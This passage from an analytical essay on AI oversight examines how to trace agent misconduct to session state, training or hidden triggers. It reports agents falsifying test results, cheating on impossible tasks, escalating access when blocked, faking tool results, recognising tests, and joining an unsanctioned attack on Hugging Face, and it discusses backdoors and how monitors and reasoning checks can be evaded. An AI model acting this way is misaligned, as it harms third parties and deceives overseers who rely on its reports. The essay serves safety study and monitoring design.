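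A new session may not be fresh if it reads the project's notes, because they can bring back stored context. The overseer therefore needs one set of runs with the notes and another without them. If the false reports appear only in the runs with the notes, the notes file is the place to look for the cause.

An accurate report in a fresh session is weaker evidence than it seems. If a conditional disposition was triggered by something in the old session, a fresh session removes that trigger along with everything else, and the disposition may remain without showing. A clean new session may also resemble a test more than the old one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

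### Running another model in the same context

If the same twelve failures lead several models to misreport, the context is probably a problem for any of them, and replacing the agent won't help much. If only one model misreports, its weights deserve more attention. The most useful comparison is with an earlier version of the same model, because it differs in fewer ways than a competitor's model does.

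The source of an act is harder to identify when models behave alike than when they differ. AISI found cheating, meaning attempts to reach a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, in every model it tested for this behaviour. The tasks may lead any capable agent to cheat, but the models could also have separately acquired the same standing disposition, because developers train them in similar ways, often with automated graders.

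A more lopsided result came from the cyber challenge in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its limits. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. By Anthropic's count, nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one was among the other models' 79. If the challenge had affected all the models equally, Mythos 5 would account for nine or more of the 10 less than one time in a thousand, so something about Mythos 5 evidently mattered.

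In September 2026, AISI reported that some agents running on OpenAI's models, when given a simulated cyber task, carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Nobody had asked for this, and the targets were out of scope. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block misuse, were off for Astra.

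Both models ran in the same setup, so the setup can't explain why Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's. But a model's weights determine its skill as well as its inclinations. Suppose both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Astra finished 97% of its attempts while Sol finished 21%. The rates of completed attacks would then roughly match those AISI found, even though the models were equally willing. To measure willingness, an overseer would have to count all attempts, including clumsy ones.

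OpenAI reports the opposite order from its own tests, saying that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, cites a simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. Astra was, however, flagged more often than Sol in that simulation for searching for credentials.

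Both rankings could be right, since Astra may behave better in most work and worse in the situation AISI built. If so, which model is more dangerous depends on what the model will be doing. AISI's 29.2% is evidence of a serious problem in one kind of context, but not yet of a standing disposition.

### Steering or capping a direction

The last comparison tests whether the late-session agent misreports because it has drifted from its usual persona. If it has, activation capping along the Assistant Axis should lower the 30% rate. If capping has no effect but steering towards "calm" lowers the rate, the agent was probably still the Assistant and under some internal pressure.

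Steering could reduce false reports merely by making the agent reason for longer, or by disrupting it so much that it writes no report at all. To control for general disruption, the overseer can also steer the agent with a random direction of the same size, and should check that the steered agent can still fix bugs.

Even a clean result doesn't show which source produced the act, because training can strengthen the same direction that a bad session activates. Comparing readings with those from a new session can help separate the two. If the "desperate" reading is 8 after the twelve failures and 1 in a new session, the session raised it. If it is 5 in both, and was 1 in an earlier version of the model, training is the more likely cause.

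### Asking whether the model stands by its claim

An overseer could also ask the agent whether it is sure. An agent playing a part might drop a false claim when challenged, while one whose training has changed what it treats as true might defend it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this idea with historical characters.

The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with a smaller Qwen model as a check, and 15 characters, including Darwin and some general types from past eras. For each character, the experiments included false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The methods for eliciting the characters were instructions, biographical examples in the context, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character,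 and Open Character Training, a longer process that trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook. Emergently misaligned models served as a comparison.

The researchers used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They scaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also put a false claim into the model's earlier reply, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

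| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On Qwen, the emergently misaligned model defended false claims 43% of the time and the role-players 17%. Across the two models, the emergently misaligned versions defended them about half of the time and the role-players about a sixth of the time. Instructions and examples in the context also changed what the models said without changing the probe's scores much. A role-player often took back its claim while still speaking as the character, so a retraction did not necessarily mean that the model had dropped the character.

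General stubbornness doesn't explain the misaligned models' behaviour either, because the misaligned Llama defended ordinary true statements only 35% of the time, less often than its harmful falsehoods. However, some of the gap between the rows could come from the claims. The researchers tested the misaligned Llama on different claims from the ones they gave the historical characters, and its rise of 0.28 is for the most affected kind, such as denials of historical atrocities. The probe might also respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

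Sturgeon and colleagues describe a "spectrum" in their abstract but call emergent misalignment "different in kind" in their conclusion. Their results fit a difference of degree better. There is some support for a difference in kind, because the shift reached subjects far from the bad medical advice used in training, and giving character training the same number of examples didn't close the gap. But a difference in kind should leave a gap that other sorts of training don't fill, and Open Character Training sits between the other two on the probe and slightly above emergent misalignment on defence. It also turned the direction that separates true from false further from its original position (a cosine of 0.40, against 0.58).

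The agent's answer to "Are you sure?" therefore gives the overseer only weak evidence of the source. If the Llama rates carried over to false test reports, a misaligned model would be about four times as likely as a role-player to defend the report, and a role-player would be about twice as likely to retract it. Nobody has shown that the rates do carry over.

How deeply a model holds a tendency is also separate from where the tendency is stored. Fine-tuning a model to role-play a character changes its weights, yet the model gives up the character's beliefs fairly easily. So an agent that readily admits its report was false could still make the same false report tomorrow.

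### Seven hundred agents and one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model running with reduced safeguards, though several models took part. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

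The seven hundred agents that did the same harmful thing had three things in common: the weights of a few models, the messages and the test. Each explains a different part of what happened, so the number of agents is weaker evidence of a standing disposition than it looks. Chance explains little of it, since over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined.

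Shared weights explain why so many agents were willing to join the attack. METR found that the agents realised it was out of scope and joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". The same tendency also seems to have appeared in other settings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to have been a one-off reaction to the July test, but this evidence doesn't show that the models would act this way in ordinary work.

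The weights alone don't explain when the agents attacked or how many did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. Those that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would begin such an attack alone, and 90% would join one that others had begun. Among 1,200 isolated agents, about one would attack. If all 1,200 could read each other's messages, that one could bring in most of the rest. Both tendencies are in the weights, but the tendency to join does no harm until an agent receives a message from one that is already attacking.

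For the same reason, an overseer shouldn't count the 700 as separate pieces of evidence, just as it shouldn't count refusals separately when the agents had read the same notebook entry. Some agents acted as recruiters, pressing others to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Central direction was limited, though. METR sampled 30 agents and found that only 9 had received work that traced back to the most prominent coordinator. The idea of starting a board also wasn't unique to one agent, since one or more others had set up a different board about five hours before the main one.

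The test conditions explain the agents' motive. Most of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given, by mistake, tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. This motive would largely disappear in a setting with solvable tasks, but a model that responds to an impossible task by attacking another company would still have a problem, which solvable tasks would only hide.

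The setting also removed restrictions that might have masked the tendency. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that OpenAI's production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, customers were safer than the incident suggests, but the guardrails would not have changed the agents' inclinations.

Most of the comparisons that would show how much each factor contributed are missing. METR couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody outside could replay an agent's session with the board removed. Agents had also faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, mostly in small tests, and a replay that starts from a faked record doesn't reproduce what the agent saw.

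METR's agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether agents would do worse in other circumstances. A fairly small experiment would answer part of this. In a sealed simulation, investigators could give new copies of the model either a solvable or an impossible task, and either an empty board or the July messages. If agents with impossible tasks and empty boards still plan attacks, the messages only made a bad tendency spread faster. If those agents give up and say the task can't be done, the messages mattered much more.

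## Which signals to watch for each source

Replays and fresh sessions help an overseer explain a false report after the user has read it, but to prevent the next one, the overseer needs a signal. A signal is something measurable before or during a run that changes the estimated chance of harmful action. Signals of a transient state appear during the run, because the state doesn't exist before then. A standing disposition is in the weights from the first session, so its signals can appear before release and in the combined records of many runs.

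A company that rents an agent can usually see the conversation and the tool calls, but only the developer, or someone running an open model, can read activations. Much of the evidence concerns harmful text rather than harmful actions. Some of the rest comes from steering experiments, which show that an internal state can cause a harmful action but not how often a high reading of that state precedes one.

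| Source | Signal | How early it comes | Access needed | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Type of the latest message | Before the reply | Conversation | Predicts drift in chat, not harmful action |
| Transient | Repeated failure | Often many steps before the act | Tool results | Preceded cheating in selected agent runs |
| Transient | Position on the Assistant Axis | While the model writes | Activations | Predicts harmful text only |
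| Transient | Emotion vectors | Shortly before the act | Activations | Steering changes harmful action in agent tests, but the hit rate is unknown |
| Transient | Persona talk in the reasoning | Before the answer or act | Reasoning text | Accompanies harmful text |
| Transient | Changed pattern of actions | Just before the act, or during it | Log of tool calls | May be part of the harmful action |
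| Standing | Shift in persona features | During training | Activations of two checkpoints | Mostly harmful text, with some link to sabotage in tests |
| Standing | Training data audit | Before or during training | Training data and graders | Finds rewarded misconduct, but hasn't been shown to predict its rate in use |
| Standing | Difference from earlier models | Before release | Both models, with the same tools | Measures harmful action if the tests use agents |
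| Standing | Small recurring violations | In testing or early use | Records of many runs | Some are harmful actions, but their link to graver harm is unproven |
| Conditional | Harm in a varied test | Before release, if a test includes the trigger | The model, or its weights for a directed search | Measures harmful action if the tests use agents |

### Warnings during a run

The easiest warning signs to check are in the text of the session. Suppose a fifth of sessions include three failed repairs in a row, and the agent misreports its test results in 1% of those sessions and 0.1% of the rest. Checking only the sessions with three failures in a row would catch about 71% of the false reports. But 99 of every 100 checks would find an accurate report, so a count of failures is mainly useful for deciding which sessions to check more thoroughly.

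The type of the latest message is just as easy to check. In chat, it predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well. But Lu and colleagues didn't study agents with tools, and a coding agent's latest input is more often an error message than an emotional disclosure.

Activations can give a warning even when the text looks normal. A tool call is text, so a developer can read the activations as the model writes a command, before it runs. Timing matters most for emotion vectors because their readings are local. If five readings of "desperate" are 1, 1, 8, 1 and 1, the average is 2.4 and the last reading doesn't show the peak. A monitor should therefore keep the highest reading, or take one whenever the agent is about to report results or run a risky command.

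Keeping the highest reading makes false alarms more likely in long sessions. If each step has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a session of 500 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm for distress alone would miss the destructive actions that Claude Mythos Preview tended to take when readings for positive emotions were high.

Mentions of a persona, such as the retrained o3-mini's "bad boy persona", are easy to search for when a model's reasoning is visible. The search would also flag a model writing a villain's lines at a user's request.

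A change in the agent's pattern of actions is the last signal to appear, but it is the closest to the harm. Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview escalate its own access when blocked, both in training and in use. An overseer can look for the same sequence in an ordinary log, such as a refused command followed by a search for passwords.

Some harmful actions leave no such trace. The case studies by Lynch and colleagues include false labels and help with fraud as well as sabotaged code. An agent can write a false label with the same tool call it would use for a true one, so the overseer has to check the label itself.

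### Warnings before release and across runs

The earliest sign of a standing disposition inside a model is a shift in persona features between checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. A developer can run the same prompts through two checkpoints and compare each feature's average activation. Latent 10, the toxic persona feature, became more active before bad advice had any visible effect on behaviour. But in the model that learned to cheat on tests, a different feature had the strongest effect on sabotage, so watching one feature isn't enough. Watching thousands takes more work, because many features that become more active have little effect on what the model does.

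Training data can reveal a problem earlier still. Anthropic's April report groups possible sources of misalignment by whether they can be detected in post-training data. An audit can find data that directly rewards misconduct, such as tasks that give a model full marks for hard-coding the expected test results. It can also find milder faults that might lead to worse behavior.

An audit of post-training data can't find harmful behaviour that a model learned in pre-training and later training failed to suppress. It will also miss faults that come from the balance of many harmless examples, and a model that deliberately behaves well during training. Anthropic expects the first two problems to be less severe, because it sees no reason for them to produce strategic or consistent misbehaviour. That expectation applies to current models and could be wrong for more capable ones.

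Anthropic also checks its training environments, the tasks in which a model earns rewards, before using them. For Claude Mythos Preview, this check found numerous faults, including potential reward hacks. Anthropic hasn't measured how well the check works, and it knows that some bad environments got through. A separate check scored environments on whether they reward goals that extend far beyond the task and whether gaining power or resources would help the model score well. None scored highly on both.

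Such checks have gaps. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerns the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a scan for power-seeking failed to run on 4% of environments. Anthropic staff then reviewed the unscanned environments and found them no more worrying than the rest. thezvi objects, more seriously, that the check assumes each task works as it appears to. If a missing file makes a task impossible, honest attempts get no reward and the environment rewards cheating, even though its description looks harmless. OpenAI's agents had received impossible tasks by mistake before they attacked Hugging Face.

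Even reading every training example may not reveal which traits a model will learn from them. Qureshi describes work by Owain Evans in which a model taught to prefer owls generated apparently meaningless sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered out owl-related references. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. A harmful trait might pass between models in the same way, so an audit should record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data as well as what the data contains.

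Comparing a new model with an earlier one measures behaviour directly and also gives a starting expectation. Anthropic argues that none of its past models showed signs of dangerous, coherent goals after release, so a new model made in much the same way probably lacks them too. It gave this argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. METR had already raised a similar concern that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one.

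thezvi expects some misbehaviour to appear abruptly. A model that can judge its chances might refrain from a risky act until the act is likely to succeed, which could be well after it first became capable of trying. If so, a smooth record across several models is weaker evidence about the next one than it looks.

Small violations after release can expose a standing disposition, and how they spread across tasks helps identify the source. Suppose an agent commits twelve minor violations in 600 runs, with 200 runs each on payment programs, websites and spreadsheets. Four violations in each kind of work would suggest a standing disposition. If all twelve occurred in one kind, the overseer should look for something in that work that triggers them, because violations that were equally likely in each kind would all fall in a single one only about once in 177,000 times.

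It is less clear what small violations predict. METR noted some low-severity misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspects there is more, some of it possibly worse. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the everyday misbehaviour of current models to a jumble of drives that performed well in training and aim at apparent success. It doesn't describe this behaviour as intentional sabotage or the pursuit of coherent hidden goals, but still treats it as a sign of serious problems.

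If that account is right, an agent that often oversells its code will probably also cut corners on other work that people judge by appearances. The overselling would be much weaker evidence that the agent would, say, copy its own weights to an outside server.

### When neither set gives a warning

A conditional disposition can pass every check made before release, because the model may behave just like one without it until the trigger appears. In the persona-switching models of Su and colleagues, the reading for "evil" stayed near its normal level without the trigger, so comparing checkpoints on ordinary prompts would have shown little, and no small violations would have accumulated. A data audit could have found the phrase planted in those models' training data, but the training data for an inductive backdoor contains no such phrase.

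Warnings during the run may come too late or not at all. The harmful command can come one step after the trigger. A model trained to insert a bug after a certain phrase could also do so while otherwise remaining the ordinary Assistant, with no change in persona or emotion to measure. NDTV quotes Anthropic as expecting narrowly targeted behaviours, such as backdoors from deliberate data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch".

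Varied testing is more likely to reveal harm because it uses runs to test new contexts instead of repeating old ones. Suppose a trigger is present in 1 in 1,000 kinds of context, and the model does harm half the time when the trigger is present. A tester who tries 100 kinds of context 100 times each has about a 10% chance of seeing any harm, because the trigger is probably in none of them. Trying 10,000 kinds once each takes the same number of runs and raises the chance to over 99%.

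The wider test would produce only about five harmful runs. Someone could easily dismiss each as an accident, so the tester should replay them all.

Testers can use known triggers as a guide and change the stated date, put unusual markers at the start of a message, show or hide signs of a grader, and run several sessions that share a memory file. But five such features with ten settings each already give 100,000 combinations, and the real trigger may depend on something nobody thought to vary. Qureshi points out that the models in Evans's work can pass standard safety evaluations and still have triggers that the evaluators don't know to try.

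A developer with access to the weights can also start from a harmful behaviour and search for inputs that cause it. *Eliciting bad contexts*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the task as making small changes to an input to maximise the harm in the output. One idea is to find an internal direction that produces bad behaviour when used for steering, then check which of a large number of natural inputs activate it. Another is to adjust an input until it activates the direction as strongly as possible.

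The inputs found this way may look nothing like the original context, and may be so artificial that no user would write them. Almost any model will misbehave in some context, so a discovered input deserves most concern when it resembles the agent's real work or when an attacker could easily supply it.

### What a single alarm can justify

When harm is rare, most of the runs that even a good monitor flags are harmless. For example, a monitor might catch 80% of harmful runs and flag 5% of harmless ones. If the agent does harm in 1 run in 10,000, a million runs include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 80 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless runs, so only about 1 in 626 flagged runs is harmful.

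The alarm is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance of harm sixteenfold. Whether to act on it depends on how long the response takes and how serious the harm would be. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, a million runs would take about 4,200 hours of work, or 52 hours for each harmful run caught. That might be worthwhile if a harmful run deletes a customer's database, but not if it sends a tactless message.

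After a single alarm, the overseer can reasonably give the agent a fresh context, which delays it by a few minutes, or have another model review the next command. The overseer would not be justified in withdrawing the agent, because that would be a mistake 625 times out of 626. A fresh context ends a transient state but does nothing about the low-rate agent. A review can stop a bad command whatever produced it, so it is the better choice when the source is unknown. Irreversible commands should wait until the review is finished.

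The same alarm is far more reliable where harm is common. In 1,000 runs of the late-session agent after its twelfth failure, about 300 include a false report. The alarm flags 240 of these and 35 of the other 700, so 87% of its flags are correct. Counting failures first and reading activations only in sessions with many failures would therefore avoid most reviews of false alarms.

Raising the threshold also makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the alarm misses more harmful runs. An alarm that flags only 0.05% of harmless runs and catches 40% of harmful ones would be right in about one of every 13 or 14 flags. In a million runs, it would miss 60 harmful ones, compared with 20 for the more sensitive alarm.

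Simple background information can greatly narrow a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content after discovering the gap in filtering. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The review looked for misuse by people, but an overseer of agents could similarly set aside runs from planned tests before reading any alarms.

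Alarms counted across many runs can justify a stronger response than a single alarm. Suppose retraining raises an agent's rate of harm from 1 in 10,000 runs to 1 in 100. The original alarm, with its 5% false alarm rate, would then flag about 575 of every 10,000 runs instead of 501. Chance alone usually moves the count by about 22, so a rise of 74 is hard to dismiss and would justify testing the new version closely, or going back to the old one while the tests run. The overseer should also check whether customers have started giving the agent different work, which could also raise the count.

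### Would repeated attempts be noticed?

Anthropic has become less confident that its models pose little risk of this kind. In its February report, it rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

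The August report argues that Anthropic would probably stop catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A model would likely need several attempts to cause such harm. Many would happen where Anthropic monitors, so it would likely detect at least one and could act before the harm became catastrophic. This version of the argument covers reversible harm from models used inside the company. Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harm and about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately works below its ability.

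The force of the argument comes from repetition. Let s be the share of attempts that a monitor covers, d the chance that it catches an attempt it covers, and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.5, one attempt has a 30% chance of detection. The chance of at least one detection rises to 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten, so even a mediocre monitor is likely to catch a model that has to keep trying.

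But a model can do harm before it is detected. If each attempt in the same example has a 30% chance of detection, and 10% of undetected attempts succeed, each attempt has a 7% chance of succeeding undetected. The model would succeed before its first detection about 19% of the time (7 divided by 37). A model might also need only one attempt if its rare trigger coincides with a good opportunity to do damage. Anthropic's April report describes this coincidence as unlikely but possible.

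Attempts may not be independent. If the monitor fails to recognise one harmful edit, it may miss the next ten for the same reason. thezvi makes the related objection that early attempts might look much like the misbehaviour Anthropic already detects and tolerates. An agent that reads a password file to finish a task could leave the same log as one that reads it to prepare for something worse.

Anthropic's late discovery that Claude models had broken into real systems gives some reason for this doubt. The missing bioweapon filters were a fault in Anthropic's safeguards rather than in a model, but The Next Web quotes the company as seeing an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Outside testers can catch some of what a developer misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI, not Anthropic, reported the incident in which Claude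 Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

The argument is much less reassuring about unknown pervasive misalignment. If misalignment affects a wide range of inputs and is still unknown, the monitors have presumably had many chances to detect it and missed it every time, so they will probably keep missing it.

For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that a monitor catches 30% of attempts of some kind, and a 10% chance that it can't recognise them at all. If a context-dependent model's trigger has never appeared, the model has made no attempts, so the lack of detections is not evidence about the monitor. The monitor then has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the model's first 20 attempts. A pervasively misaligned model might already have made 20 attempts without being detected. A working monitor would miss all 20 less than 0.1% of the time, so the probability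 that this monitor can't recognise them is more than 99%. Its chance of catching any of the next 20 is then under 1%.

Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, and it relies mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. thezvi agrees that it is unlikely but thinks even "somewhat likely" overstates the chance of mitigating the harm, for much the same reason as in the calculation. Both of Anthropic's claims depend on models being poor at hiding misbehaviour. thezvi notes that Anthropic concedes in the report that many of its other claims would also fail if models were good at hiding it.

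METR reviewed similar claims about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but was unsure whether the model was unable to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR objected that the evidence on concealment was limited and didn't include training a model to conceal things as well as possible. It also said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The lack of major incidents is reassuring about frequent, visible harm, but it is weak evidence about harm that nobody would notice or that needs a rare opportunity.

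### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's alignment assessment, which relied heavily on artificial scenarios. Some of these were honeypots, situations that tempt a model to misbehave while testers watch. Anthropic argued that generating new scenarios for each run reduced the problem. METR expects that models can still recognise them as artificial, and it recommended studying more deeply how this affects their behaviour.

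Training that makes a model seek reward may also make its cheating depend on how a task is described. Researchers gave Anthropic's experimental reward-seeking version of Claude Opus 4.8 programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. It cheated significantly less when they described the setup as a test for reward hacking, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour in such a test. According to thezvi, the same change of description made no significant difference to how often the model cheated before this training.

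The difference between the two versions of the test can be a signal. If an agent cheats in 40% of ordinary runs and 5% of runs that mention a test, the overseer learns that good results in obvious tests don't carry over to ordinary runs. If it cheats equally often in both, either the mention of a test doesn't affect it or it had already recognised both versions as tests. A customer could run this comparison, since it needs no access to activations.

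Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In one of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic analysed, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of harming real people or systems. An overseer therefore shouldn't dismiss a harmful action just because the agent said it thought nothing was real.

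### Reasoning and readings under training pressure

The same incident shows why written reasoning can mislead. The environment had given Claude Mythos 5 clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic found the model's actions consistent with knowing this. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the agent was practising on a simulation. Comparing the reasoning with the actions revealed the mismatch, but the reasoning alone would have been a poor warning sign.

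The think tank CSIS warns that some of the best tools for studying misalignment, such as inspecting visible reasoning, may be fragile. Much of Anthropic's case depends on this tool. Part of Anthropic's evidence that models can't hide misbehaviour well is that they struggle to solve problems without writing out the steps and to leave things out of their reasoning. A model that got better at either could show fewer warning signs without becoming any safer.

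Training can cause the same loss of value. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of training runs and mentions it in its reasoning in 80% of those, so a monitor flags 8% of all runs. The developer then penalises flagged runs until the monitor flags only 0.5%. The monitor would give this reading whether the agent now cheats in about 0.6% of runs and still mentions it 80% of the time, or cheats as often as before and mentions it only 5% of the time.

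thezvi argues that any use of monitoring results in training decisions, beyond treating them as an emergency alarm, will push models towards hiding what the monitors look for. He also reports that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". This may be hard to avoid completely. A developer who finds a model cheating will want to fix it, and if the fix works only on cheating that the monitor can see, the remaining cheating will be harder to find.

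Readings of activations probably have the same weakness. If a developer trained a model to keep its "desperate" reading low, the model might stop cheating after repeated failures, or it might cheat just as often in a state that the direction no longer measures. Steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat while its text stayed composed, which shows that calm text isn't proof of a calm state. If training had rewarded calm readings, they would be equally poor evidence.

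Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some signals out of training. For example, they could train against one set of violations and use a different set, in different kinds of work, only for measurement. thezvi applies the same principle to the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic's August report examines. Defences against those eight are good evidence about other dangers only if Anthropic didn't design the defences with the eight in mind.

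Checks of results are also harder for a model to evade than checks of what it writes about its work. If the overseer runs the payment program's tests on a separate machine that the agent can't change, three will fail no matter what the agent wrote in its reasoning.
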